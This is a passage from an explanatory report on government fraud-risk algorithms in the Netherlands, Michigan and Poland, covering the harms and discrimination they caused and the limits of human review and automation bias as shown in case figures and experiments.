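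Finally, the official could mark the mother for "special handling", which sent every later application or change she made to manual review. Officials did this in 91 of the 100 cases where they had stopped the benefit.

### The model, the fraud hunts and the reading of the law

Parents could also end up in this process without being selected by the model. In 2013 several parts of the tax authority set up a joint team, the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), to pursue people who organised fraud on behalf of others. It concentrated on childcare organisations. When the team suspected one, Toeslagen could review the parents who used it, even if nothing was odd about their own claims.

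People chose these targets using tips and database searches, some of which involved nationality. In July 2013 Toeslagen ordered a monthly list of all applicants' nationalities to spot unusual activity by particular groups. In two investigations staff retrieved the details of every applicant with a certain nationality. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens could not establish how often the monthly search had run, because an employee had deleted the searches, citing the GDPR.

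The tax authority also kept a blacklist, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), in which staff registered hand-selected fraud tips. Staff also put about half of the people on the blacklist on a separate watch list, and Van Huffelen concedes in her letter that it is unclear why they chose some people and not others. Anyone on the watch list faced a manual review of each application or change for a long time. The tax authority switched the blacklist off in February 2020.

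The all-or-nothing reading of the law, which the courts long accepted, affected parents however they came to an official's attention. According to Amnesty, the tax authority also had a financial incentive to demand as much as possible, because it had to recover enough from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of its detection methods.

No one knows how many victims each of these produced. Of the more than 80,000 people the model selected for checks on childcare or rent benefit, about 5,500 were also recognised victims of the affair, according to figures Toeslagen published in January 2024. This overlap does not prove that the model caused the harm, and the government was still assessing claims at the time. Toeslagen's study gives no comparable totals for the group investigations or the blacklist. The groups also overlap, since one parent might have a high score and a place on the watch list,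 and then lose the whole benefit because of a signature.

The study compared childcare applications that the model had selected with others that Toeslagen had checked because the benefit was large. After excluding a subgroup chosen because its members were recognised victims, the researchers found 146 recognised victims among 500 people in the model's group and 145 among 500 in the other. These are not the rates among all parents, because the researchers had drawn equal numbers of cases for each outcome. But they suggest that what happened during the check did more damage than the method of selection. The model still determined who was checked, and foreign nationals were checked more often.

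### When officials make every decision

If officials decided all these cases, more human review might seem pointless. The agency's study partly supports that objection, because it found no sign that officials had treated the people selected by the model more harshly than others. A second official following the same instructions would also have demanded €12,000 from the mother, much as a conscientious officer would have confirmed a Robodebt.

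But officials had discretion mainly where it could make things worse for the parent. They could ask for a year's worth of evidence instead of a few documents, or mark her for special handling, for which the guidelines gave no conclusive instructions. According to Amnesty's account of the 2020 inquiry, they had little or no room to adapt the outcome to a family's circumstances. The official in the example has the bank statements and can see that €50 is missing, but lacks the authority to ask for €48. Telling the official why the model had picked the case would not have provided that authority.

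Seeing the reasons would have mattered more for detecting the discrimination. An official who saw that nationality had raised a score could have objected years before the regulator did. But an official cannot tell from one file that a whole group is over-represented. That requires comparing many cases, which Toeslagen did in November 2019, the last month it ran the model, after an advisory committee asked about the 1,000 highest scores in a single month.

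Toeslagen also trained the model on officials' decisions, using the results of its reviews of people on the watch list as examples of correct and incorrect applications. If an official rejected a whole claim over €50, that claim presumably became an example of an incorrect application, and similar parents may then have scored higher. Human review could not correct the model's errors while officials' harsh decisions helped determine what counted as an error.

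More review of the same kind would therefore probably have achieved little. Even with the same model, officials could have prevented much of the financial ruin if they had had the power to recover only what parents actually owed and a duty to call them before stopping their payments, though foreign parents would still have faced more checks than Dutch ones.

### What the two inquiries found

The first parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020. According to Amnesty International's summary, the committee found that for years parents had no chance of proving their innocence. The cabinet fell the following month.

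The second inquiry, which covered the government's fraud policy more broadly, published *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law") in February 2024. It found that Toeslagen had confused the risk of a mistaken application with the risk of a fraudulent one. It criticised the model for lacking statistically relevant indicators and any correction for bias, and criticised how unlawfully processed data and risk scores had spread. In the committee's view, using the model had led to unequal treatment and stigmatisation.

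Toeslagen published its own, milder study ten months later, but the two do not really conflict. The study examined whether officials were harsher on people selected by the model than on people selected in other ways, and both groups faced the same strict rules. By design, it did not assess whether the model had selected the right people or whether the decisions in their cases were correct.

### Families and compensation

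Parents could apply for compensation until the end of 2023, according to a progress report on Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government's publications site. More than 69,000 applied. The government told the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, that the organisation handling the claims had assessed all of them by the end of 2025. A recognised victim receives at least €30,000, and the average is €40,400. According to official answers published by the Senate in March 2026, about 60 per cent received exactly the minimum, and the total had passed €1.7 billion.

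Dividing that total by the average gives roughly 42,000 recognised parents, far more than the 26,000 that many accounts mention. (The model also selected 26,000 childcare applications, but that figure is unrelated.) The higher number is disputed. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) relayed an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose seven sources had been closely involved in the assessments. They said that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents, and that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, which delayed help for the real victims. The parents do not have to pay the money back.

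Some parents may also have been wrongly rejected at first. Official answers reproduced on berthub.eu show that 14,805 parents failed a quick first check and were recognised only after a full assessment. If NRC's sources are right, some of those first rejections may have been correct. Even reviewers with every reason to be generous evidently find it hard to establish years later who was wronged.

Many parents are still waiting for compensation for further losses. One route, MijnHerstel, opened last winter and has since sped up, according to 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). Another route, through a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, handles about 300 claims a month. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that it must handle at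 least 675 a month for everyone entitled to extra compensation to have an offer by the end of 2027. In October the government sent parliament a bill setting out the steps and deadlines for the support parents get from their municipalities, according to Enneking's *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (2026).

The state may have to pay still more. On 25 November 2026 the Hague District Court published a ruling in a case brought by the children of an affected parent. The court held the state liable for the harm they had suffered, according to *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026), a set of questions put to the government on 3 December.

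## SyRI and later fraud-risk systems: flagging people without calling it a decision

Toeslagen's model selected benefit claims for an official to decide. SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "risk indication system") was used at an earlier stage, to search records the government already held and list people worth investigating for fraud. The Dutch government argued that listing someone was not a decision, because officials still had to look into the case. Amsterdam later made the same argument about its own welfare model.

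### How SyRI produced a risk report

Dutch agencies had been linking their files in joint anti-fraud projects for about a decade before a law gave SyRI a formal basis in 2014. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the judgment that ended SyRI, describes how the system worked.

1. Two or more public bodies formed an alliance and asked the Minister of Social Affairs and Employment to run SyRI for a particular project. Municipalities, two national benefits agencies, the tax authority, the immigration service and the labour inspectorate could all take part.
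2. They sent their records to the Inlichtingenbureau, a foundation that handles data exchange for municipalities. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, fines, property, housing, debts, benefits, pensions, education and health insurance.
3. The foundation linked the records and replaced names, addresses and citizen service numbers with codes. It kept the key in a separate file.
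4. A computer compared the coded records with a risk model. Each indicator was worth a number of points, with more points for rarer circumstances, and a high enough total made someone a "potential hit".
5. The foundation decoded the hits and passed them on to analysts at the labour inspectorate, who judged which people were worth investigating.
6. The minister sent a risk report on each of those people to the bodies that had asked for the project.

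The State gave the court a few examples of what might raise suspicion, such as a person receiving social assistance as a single householder but a healthcare allowance for married couples. The State never disclosed the actual indicators, the points or the cut-off because, it said, people could then adjust their behaviour.

A risk report stayed in a register for up to two years, and the police and prosecutors could request it. Nobody had to tell the person concerned, who could ask to see the register but would first have to suspect they were in it. The government had to announce each project in the official gazette, but presumably few benefit recipients read it. By the time of the judgment, the government had run five projects under the new law, all in districts it considered problematic.

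### The State's defence and the court's answer

A state secretary had told parliament that one of the participating bodies had to examine any discrepancy before making a decision with legal consequences. The law also barred agencies from taking enforcement action based on a risk report alone. The defence had some merit, because analysts and then investigators looked at a case before anyone lost a benefit.

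The civil society groups that sued the State, joined by the trade union federation FNV, replied that the risk report was itself an automated decision prohibited by GDPR Article 22. They argued that neither the analysts' removal of false positives (people the model had wrongly flagged) nor the later investigation was meaningful human intervention.

On 5 February 2020 the court ruled against the State, but on a different ground. It applied Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and allows the government to interfere only when necessary in a democratic society. The judges accepted that fighting benefit fraud was a pressing need and that the government should use new technology for it, but they objected to the lack of safeguards. Because the model was secret, the court could not check the State's claim that SyRI was a simple decision tree, and a person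 could hardly contest a risk report. The judges found it hard to imagine any personal data that the 17 categories did not cover. Each participating body assessed only whether its own data were necessary, and no independent party reviewed a whole project beforehand.

The Hague District Court also held that a risk report, despite having no legal effect, significantly affected the person's private life before an official took any decision, and even if no investigation or penalty followed.

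The analysts' check was also not enough for the court to uphold the law. The judges saw a risk that the model would link people to fraud because of low income or an immigrant background, and they considered a human check for errors insufficient to remove it. They gave the check little weight as a safeguard because nobody outside could see how the analysts made the final selection, the people concerned heard nothing about it, and the data protection authority supervised the system only in general terms and afterwards. They did not find that the analysts were careless.

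The court expressly gave no opinion on whether SyRI met the full definition of automated decision-making or whether an exception applied, although people sometimes cite the judgment as a ruling on Article 22. It did draw on regulators' guidelines on that article when it concluded that a risk report had a significant effect, which is one of the things Article 22 requires. It did not rule on the other GDPR articles the claimants had invoked. The EU Court of Justice took up the related question of when a score is itself a decision in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling.

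The claimants won less than they had wanted. The court declared the provisions on SyRI non-binding for the claimant organisations and the people they represented. It left the general power to share data for fraud control in place and refused to order the State to publish the risk models or destroy the data. The judges found the legislation unlawful "in its current form", so a version with stronger safeguards might have survived.

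### Rotterdam: who the model suspected

Because of SyRI's secrecy, nobody could measure whom it flagged. More is known about Rotterdam, which used a model from 2017 to 2021 to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and its code, as well as its training data, which the city had disclosed by accident.

The model turned 315 facts about a person into a score between 0 and 1. It combined 500 decision trees, each a chain of up to nine questions, such as whether the person was a woman. The facts included age, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' assessments, some of them about people's appearance. On average, the city investigated the 1,000 highest scorers each year. Some only had to show bank statements or proof of address, while others had a home visit, during which investigators reportedly sifted through laundry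 and counted toothbrushes.

To isolate the effect of one characteristic, the journalists copied the training data, changed only that characteristic for everyone, and compared the scores. People with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be in the high-risk group as people with good Dutch, and women 1.25 times as likely as men. Parents were over-represented by a factor of 1.7, but having one child by itself accounted for a factor of only 1.09. Other characteristics that parents tend to share explained the rest. When the journalists gave everyone the profile of a migrant mother, the model flagged more than five times as many people as when they gave everyone the profile of a single Dutch man.

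A fraud model is meant to give some people higher scores than others, so these ratios do not show that the model was wrong about any group. Lighthouse Reports did not have investigation results by group, so it could not tell whether women, for example, also had more errors in their files.

However, the city's own evaluation suggests that the model was only 50 per cent more accurate than choosing people at random. When Rotterdam chose people at random, it found a breach of the rules, deliberate or not, in about 21 per cent of cases. If the two figures measure the same thing, roughly 31 or 32 of every 100 people the model flagged would have broken the rules, and the city would have investigated the rest needlessly.

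The training data help explain this. About half the people in them had broken a rule, because many had come to the city's attention through anonymous tips or investigations of particular groups. The data contained only 52 people under 27, while a representative set of that size would have had about 880. Yet age influenced the score more than anything else, and being young raised it. Rotterdam changed the variables four times, found it could not remove the bias, and suspended the model in 2021.

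### Amsterdam: a careful design that still failed

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes with Smart Check, a model that screened new welfare applications. Caseworkers normally decided which applications to send to investigators, and the city hoped the model would choose fewer people and choose them more accurately.

In *Researchworthiness*, the public Algorithm Register entry on Smart Check, the city wrote, "There is no automated decision-making." One employee would check whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second would investigate it, and a third, from another department, would decide. The city also planned instructions and training to counter automation bias. On paper, this was serious human review, with more separate steps than many agencies provide.

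It could not make an investigation harmless, though. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that investigators could request bank records, summon applicants and in some cases visit their homes unannounced. Payments might be delayed in the meantime. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, said that more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, and that the city could then have "wrongly harassed people".

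The model used only 15 facts, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, then tested it on earlier applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The first version was still biased. The table gives results from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which used figures the city calculated at the journalists' request.

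| Measure, first version of Smart Check | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Among applicants with nothing to investigate, non-Dutch applicants were about 1.7 times as likely to be flagged as Dutch applicants. But an investigator who saw only flagged applications would have thought the model was biased against Dutch applicants, because flags on Dutch applicants were wrong more often, as the last row shows.

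The city chose to equalise the second row, so that each group bore the same share of mistaken investigations. It retrained the model, giving more weight to Western applicants whose files had deserved investigation and to non-Western applicants whose files had not. This largely removed the gap between the groups. But full-time parents became even more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and the gap in the last row grew. Lighthouse Reports points out that measures of fairness are mathematically guaranteed to conflict when the true rates differ between groups, so narrowing the gap in the third row widens the gap in the first row, the last row or both.

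Amsterdam then tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in the summer of 2023. This time it wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. Staff checks of the flagged applications let the city compare the results by group and see that the model was failing. The city stopped the pilot in November 2023, after spending an estimated €500,000 plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. In 2025 Bodaar ruled out using AI to evaluate welfare applicants again, and the register lists Smart Check as out of use.

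Stopping the model did not make the selection fair, because the city went back to relying on caseworkers, who in its own tests had been more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out to the reporters that this was also a decision, in favour of a process with its own biases. The city had promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times.

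### Student grants: officials who made the bias worse

The Dutch education agency, Dienst Uitvoering Onderwijs (DUO), left far more of the selection to people. Students who live away from their parents can get an extra grant, and DUO looked for students who claimed it while still living at home. A simple risk profile gave more points to younger students, students in vocational education and students registered close to their parents' address. DataGuidance reports that the Dutch data protection authority found these criteria were based on "experience and common sense" and had no objective justification.

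An official then went down the list in order of risk and chose whom to check, following work instructions. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) used national statistics to follow the 248,650 students who received the grant in February 2014 through each stage.

| Stage in 2014 | Share of students with a non-European migration background |
|---|---|
| All recipients of the grant | 22.0% |
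| After the risk profile, among those it ranked as high risk | 36.0% |
| Among the 2,810 students whom officials chose for a check | 63.2% |

The officials increased the imbalance more than the profile did. Among students in the high-risk categories, officials were 5.5 times as likely to choose those with a non-European background as those of Dutch origin. Across all recipients, students with a non-European background were three times as likely to get a home visit that found no misuse.

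Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, and did not investigate the cause of the imbalance. The work instructions may partly explain it. For example, officials did not send investigators to student houses, and treated registration at a relative's address as a reason for a visit. An official could follow both rules without considering anyone's background and still produce a very unequal list.

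Later stages of review did not correct the imbalance in whom DUO checked. The objection procedure seems to have been even-handed, since students of every origin were equally likely to succeed when they objected to a finding of misuse. But in the four years studied, between 79 and 85 per cent of the objectors had a non-European background, because DUO had checked so many more of them. According to Erasmus Magazine's *10,000 students to receive compensation after discriminatory fraud checks*, DUO also lost one in four of the court cases that students brought. The discrimination became undeniable only when it emerged that almost all these students had a migration background.

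The government apologised in March 2024 and decided that November to reverse every financial penalty imposed under this method since 2012. *Studiefinanciering* (2026), a letter to parliament of 2 April from the Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science, accepts that the State is liable because DUO breached the ban on discrimination, the GDPR and, in the home visits, the right to privacy. Of the nearly 25,000 students selected between 2012 and 2023, about 10,000 had received a penalty. They can get €2,000 plus interest, or ask for an individual assessment of their losses.

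About 12,000 other students had a home visit but no penalty. DUO never took a decision against them, but the State plans to offer each of them €500 for non-material harm. The offer comes close to an official admission that being selected and visited can itself do harm. The ministry expects the whole operation to cost €80 million, about half of it for administration, and to last until 2030.

### Why investigators cannot correct the selection

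Even perfect investigators could not have solved this problem. Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 benefit recipients, 100 of whom have an error in their file. A model flags 300 people in group A and 100 in group B, and within each group it is no better than chance at picking out the files with errors. The investigators find every error in the files they open and clear the other people they check.

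| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with an error in their file | 100 | 100 |
| People flagged and investigated | 300 | 100 |
| Errors found | 30 | 10 |
| People investigated for nothing | 270 | 90 |
| Errors nobody finds | 70 | 90 |

Each group has 900 people whose files are in order. Officials investigate 30 per cent of them in group A and 10 per cent in group B. The investigators can spare the 270 people in group A a wrongful debt, but only after those people have been through interviews, home visits and perhaps delayed payments.

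Investigators could not detect the difference from their own cases. One in ten of the files they review contains an error in both groups, so the model seems equally reliable for each. They might notice that three-quarters of their cases come from group A, but to know that this was wrong, they would need to know the size of each group and how many errors there are among people the model did not flag. They never see the 810 people in group B who were not flagged and whose files contain no errors.

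The results can also make the bias look justified. The agency has found 30 errors in group A and 10 in group B, so someone could easily conclude that group A breaks the rules three times as often. If the agency treats everyone it did not investigate as free of errors, its records will show an error rate of 3 per cent in group A and 1 per cent in group B. A new model trained on those records could learn to flag group A again.

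The groups may differ, and an agency may then have grounds for checking one more often. But it cannot establish a difference from cases its own model selected. It has to check a random sample from both groups, large enough to compare them. Rotterdam checked some people at random but did not give Lighthouse Reports the results by group. DUO's random sample was too small to show whether students with a migration background misused the grant more often. The French benefits agency CNAF confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its fraud model for bias.

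SyRI's analysts were also supposed to look for false negatives, people the model had wrongly passed over. They seem to have had no way of finding any, because the foundation sent them only the hits. The foundation then had to destroy its remaining files within four weeks. This protected the privacy of the people SyRI had not flagged, but it also destroyed the linked records needed to compare them with the people it had flagged.

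## How often reviewers correct the system, and why they often do not

An investigator who sees only flagged people cannot fix how they were selected, but may still be able to correct an individual result. Figures from two public agencies give some idea of how often that happens. Michigan re-examined more than 60,000 findings of unemployment fraud, some made by a computer alone and others also handled by an investigator. Poland's employment service counted how often its staff changed the category a computer had given a job seeker.

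### Michigan: fraud findings with and without an investigator

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a program called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to identify fraud and impose penalties. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* describes the process using court documents and interviews with lawyers. MiDAS searched the records of employers and claimants and flagged possible fraud. It sent a questionnaire to a mailbox on the benefits website, which people might have had no reason to check, and gave them 10 days to respond. They were then sent a letter accusing them of fraud, which they had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. State law provided for penalties of 400 per cent, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

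In most cases nobody at the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency ever looked at the file. The agency stopped making findings this way in August 2015 and later reviewed all the fraud findings from the period that people had not appealed. The agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports the results.

| How the agency reached the original finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Number reversed (approximate) |
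|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

Many accounts give an error rate of 93 per cent instead. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that figure from an early check, which covered 22,427 of about 53,600 cases (Associated Press, 2017). The later figure of 85 per cent is the better one to use because it covers far more of the computer's findings.

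A reversal did not necessarily mean that the person owed nothing. The agency said that in most reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS had therefore often correctly identified an overpayment but wrongly classified it as fraud. A mismatch between two records cannot show whether someone lied, misunderstood a form or relied on an employer's mistake.

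The investigators may not account for the whole difference between 85 and 44 per cent, because the agency did not assign cases to them at random. If it sent them the cases with the strongest evidence, fewer of their findings would have been reversed even if they had added nothing. Their effect was larger than the difference shows if the agency instead sent them the difficult cases.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency had reversed 6,872 of the first 14,454 cases with staff involvement. In 72 per cent of the reversals, the agency had originally averaged the person's wages over a whole quarter. Robodebt averaged income in the same way, but over a year.

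Until the US Department of Labor disallowed the practice, an investigator who followed the agency's method would have confirmed the finding. If the agency had let the averaged cases stand, it would have reversed only about 13 per cent of the cases it had checked by then.

Another 15 per cent of the reversals came after the agency reached the claimant and obtained new information. These are perhaps the clearest cases in which an ordinary conversation could have prevented a false accusation. But the agency reversed the averaged cases unless the employer supplied weekly wages, which employers were often reluctant to do, so some of those claimants may have been overpaid. The reversal rate partly reflects what the agency could prove once it bore the burden of proof.

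Michigan then passed a law banning fraud findings that no person had verified. The law would prevent a repeat of the findings in the first row of the table, but a person was already involved in those in the second row. The people affected waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement, according to the University of Michigan (2024).

### Poland: six changes in a thousand

Poland's profiling algorithm put about a third of unemployed people in the lowest of its three categories, which excluded them from most training and job programmes. They could not appeal, but the counsellor who interviewed them could change the category. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, cite ministry figures showing that counsellors did so in 0.58 per cent of cases.

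Counsellors knew they could change the category, since 49.3 per cent of them had done so at least once. But a counsellor who made a change had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect, while accepting the computer's result required no explanation. The software also displayed a warning, highlighted in green, that it registered every change.

Counsellors had little time for explanations anyway. In 2014 each was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people. The average interview lasted 5.2 minutes that December, and in 2015 more than two-thirds of interviews took four minutes or less. In one understaffed office, counsellors needed about seven minutes per person and the office processed 60 to 70 people a day, or seven to eight hours of interviewing.

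The lowest category also meant less work for counsellors, who might see people in it only twice a year but met some in the middle category every week. One counsellor considered it "a big plus" that she did not have to take care of people in the lowest category, because it left her time for those she could help. She had many people to see, so this was not simply callousness, but it gave her a reason not to correct a doubtful result.

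The 0.58 per cent figure nevertheless leaves out much of what counsellors did. The computer took eight of its 24 answers from existing records, and the counsellor entered the rest. Official guidance advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire from the person they were interviewing. Counsellors asked open questions and then chose from a fixed list of 22 reasons why someone might find it hard to take up work, which did not include homelessness. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" when she thought the real obstacle was the lack of an address. Some counsellors made sure that a homeless person ended up in the lowest category whatever the score.

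*Profiling the unemployed* (2018), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, reports that many staff regarded the computer as the definitive decision-maker, while others used its result as one part of a broader assessment or adjusted the category to what the unemployed person wanted. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) also describes staff who were critical of the algorithm and worked around it without openly correcting it. If a counsellor picked answers that produced the category she wanted, the software recorded no override.

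This hidden discretion was a poor substitute for review. The unemployed person could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked, and a supervisor checking the record would see only an unchanged score. The discretion could also harm people as easily as help them. The government withdrew the system after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it on procedural data protection grounds (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025, *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*).

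### What an override rate leaves out

Reviewers of an accurate system should rarely change its output, so a low override rate does not by itself prove that review exists in name only. Baum and Laux point out that someone who watches a system and deliberately leaves it alone may be overseeing it well, provided they would have stepped in if the output had been wrong.

Suppose three offices each review 1,000 yes-or-no decisions made by a computer. Reviewers in office A find every error. Those in office B find only a few obvious ones, and those in office C change one decision in five at random.

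| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions by the computer | 10 | 200 | 200 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% | 20% |
| Wrong decisions corrected | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Right decisions made wrong | 0 | 0 | 160 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 0 | 190 | 320 |

Offices A and B have the same override rate, although A's review is perfect and B's is nearly useless. Office C has by far the highest rate, but it would have done better with no reviewers. To tell the three apart, someone has to decide a sample of cases again from the evidence and compare the results with the offices' decisions. Michigan did something like this only after it had accused people.

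Such a comparison would be harder in Poland, because "employment potential" has no obvious correct value. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) expect this problem with many oversight decisions, since it may be impossible to say what an unbiased reviewer would have concluded. Even so, counsellors had about 15 seconds per question and no box to record homelessness, so it is hard to believe that only six profiles in a thousand deserved a change. The interview times, the warning and the managers who discouraged overrides are much better evidence of nominal review than the 0.58 per cent override rate.

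### What happens in experiments

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by choosing the cases themselves and assigning the advice at random. The results of such experiments do not support the idea that officials believe all advice from a computer.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave Dutch participants a prediction of teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence about the same teachers. Participants who thought the prediction came from an algorithm did not follow it more often than those who thought it came from a human expert, either in the first study, with 605 participants, or in the second, with 904.

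The second study also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, and it was about as strong with human advice as with algorithmic advice. They then repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, shortly after the childcare benefits affair. They again found no automation bias, but this time no selective adherence either. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, though a single study done so soon after the scandal cannot show whether the effect lasted.

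*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a Joint Research Centre experiment that the EDPS cites on reviewers' independence, found a different pattern. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. They used the results to train models that predicted who would do well. A "generic" model used gender and nationality and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat, while a "fair" model left both out.

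The researchers then recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking, who each chose between two applicants 12 times. Of the participants, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair model and 477 had the generic one. The screen showed how the model graded each characteristic, and the researchers told participants that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if the applicants they chose had performed well.

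Most of them would have earned more by following the AI every time. But even when one applicant was two grades ahead, participants chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time, and they earned no more with the AI than without it. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a computer's advice even when it is good. (They had not tested the models on a separate set of applicants, so a real agency's advice might deserve less trust.)

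The professionals mostly disregarded the AI's advice, but it still influenced whom they chose. Without AI, participants slightly favoured women, but with the generic model they discriminated against women and against Italians. The fair model removed the bias against men but did not reduce the nationality bias. The 477 people with the generic model together made more than 5,700 choices, so even a weak influence in one direction was enough to disadvantage a group. In its summary of the experiment, the EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

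More recent evidence suggests that some groups use advice better than others. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that people at the United States Military Academy had better-calibrated views of AI than the general public and were less prone to automation bias. The paper links this to training in decision-making and AI. But the Academy selects its students, and they differ from the public in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training. The paper also found that reducing automation bias does not necessarily reduce algorithm aversion.

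Experience with a system may not help reviewers much in correcting its errors. Walter (2023) cites an online experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants could not identify and improve incorrect recommendations. An article in The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor advice, even after several rounds and with an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

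At least one encouraging result comes from real work, in a setting fairly close to a benefits office. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a US hotline for reports of child maltreatment, where staff saw a risk score before deciding whether to open an investigation. Some scores were wrong, and staff were less likely to follow those than correct ones, even though overriding a recommendation required a supervisor's approval. Unlike the participants in most experiments, they could compare the score with other information about the family.

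That difference affects how far the results apply to a benefits office. An official there can often check the computer's result against a payslip or by telephone, which should make errors easier to find than in a laboratory. But the JRC paid its participants for accuracy, whereas a benefits official may have a daily target and may learn that a confirmed debt was wrong only if the person objects. In follow-up interviews, the JRC's participants complained of the same lack of feedback and asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

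These studies mostly concern scores, grades and predictions. Using a language model to summarise case files creates a different risk. When ChatGPT was new, people readily spotted its factual errors, as the article in The Parliament Magazine notes, but most easily on subjects they knew. An official who reads only the summary cannot notice that it omits a payslip that would have cleared the claimant. The official would have to open the original file to find it, so the summary would save less time.

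### Why reviewers leave the output alone

A reviewer may lack the evidence to correct a decision. In another 7.5 per cent of the reversals in Michigan's interim count, the agency had received information after the original decision and not acted on it. More explanation of the algorithm would not have helped in those cases. The JRC's participants saw a detailed breakdown of every grade and still did no better than people without AI, whereas the hotline staff knew something about the family that did not come from the score. Facts about the person are probably more useful for correcting an individual result than facts about the model. Training can teach officials which documents to ask for, but they still have to obtain them. Discrimination is different, because an official may recognise it only on seeing that nationality raised a score.

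Workload has a more direct effect. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites earlier research in which complex tasks and time pressure increased reliance on decision support. *Computer Says No* (2021), a paper on responsibility in organisations, cites evidence that people rely less blindly on a system when they have less to keep in mind. The Polish counsellors had a complex task and little time, with 16 answers to enter in about five minutes. Targets can also influence which cases get attention. Polish employment offices received extra money for good results and could pay it out as bonuses, so managers encouraged staff to concentrate on people who were likely to find work anyway. Training does not reduce the workload or change the targets, and files pile up while staff are on a course.

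Overriding can also be risky for the reviewer. A counsellor who accepts a wrong category can blame the computer if anyone notices, but if she changes a category and turns out to be wrong, her name is on the justification. Training may make her more confident of being right, but it does not change what happens to her if she is wrong. Both papers report that people examine decisions more carefully when they expect to answer for them, yet Poland required counsellors to explain themselves only when they disagreed with the computer. An office that wanted careful decisions could also ask for reasons in a random sample of the cases where staff had agreed with it.

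Some reviewers see a mistake but have no power to correct it. Robodebt staff could not override the automated process, and a Dutch official who found €50 missing could not reduce a demand for €12,000. Michigan's investigators may have been in a similar position over averaged wages, though the published figures do not show whether any objected. Better training would only have made the problem clearer to such reviewers, so the remedy has to come from whoever writes the rules.

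Reviewers who have the evidence, time and authority to correct a wrong answer, and risk nothing by disagreeing, may still accept it because of automation bias. This bias takes two forms. An official may confirm a debt despite a payslip that disproves it, or may overlook a problem because the computer raised no alert. *Computer Says No* describes the bias as a mental shortcut, in which people follow the recommendation instead of looking for information. Training is most likely to help with this problem, particularly if officials practise on cases with known errors and learn the results. It would also have to teach them when to trust the system, or they might end up like the reviewers in office C.

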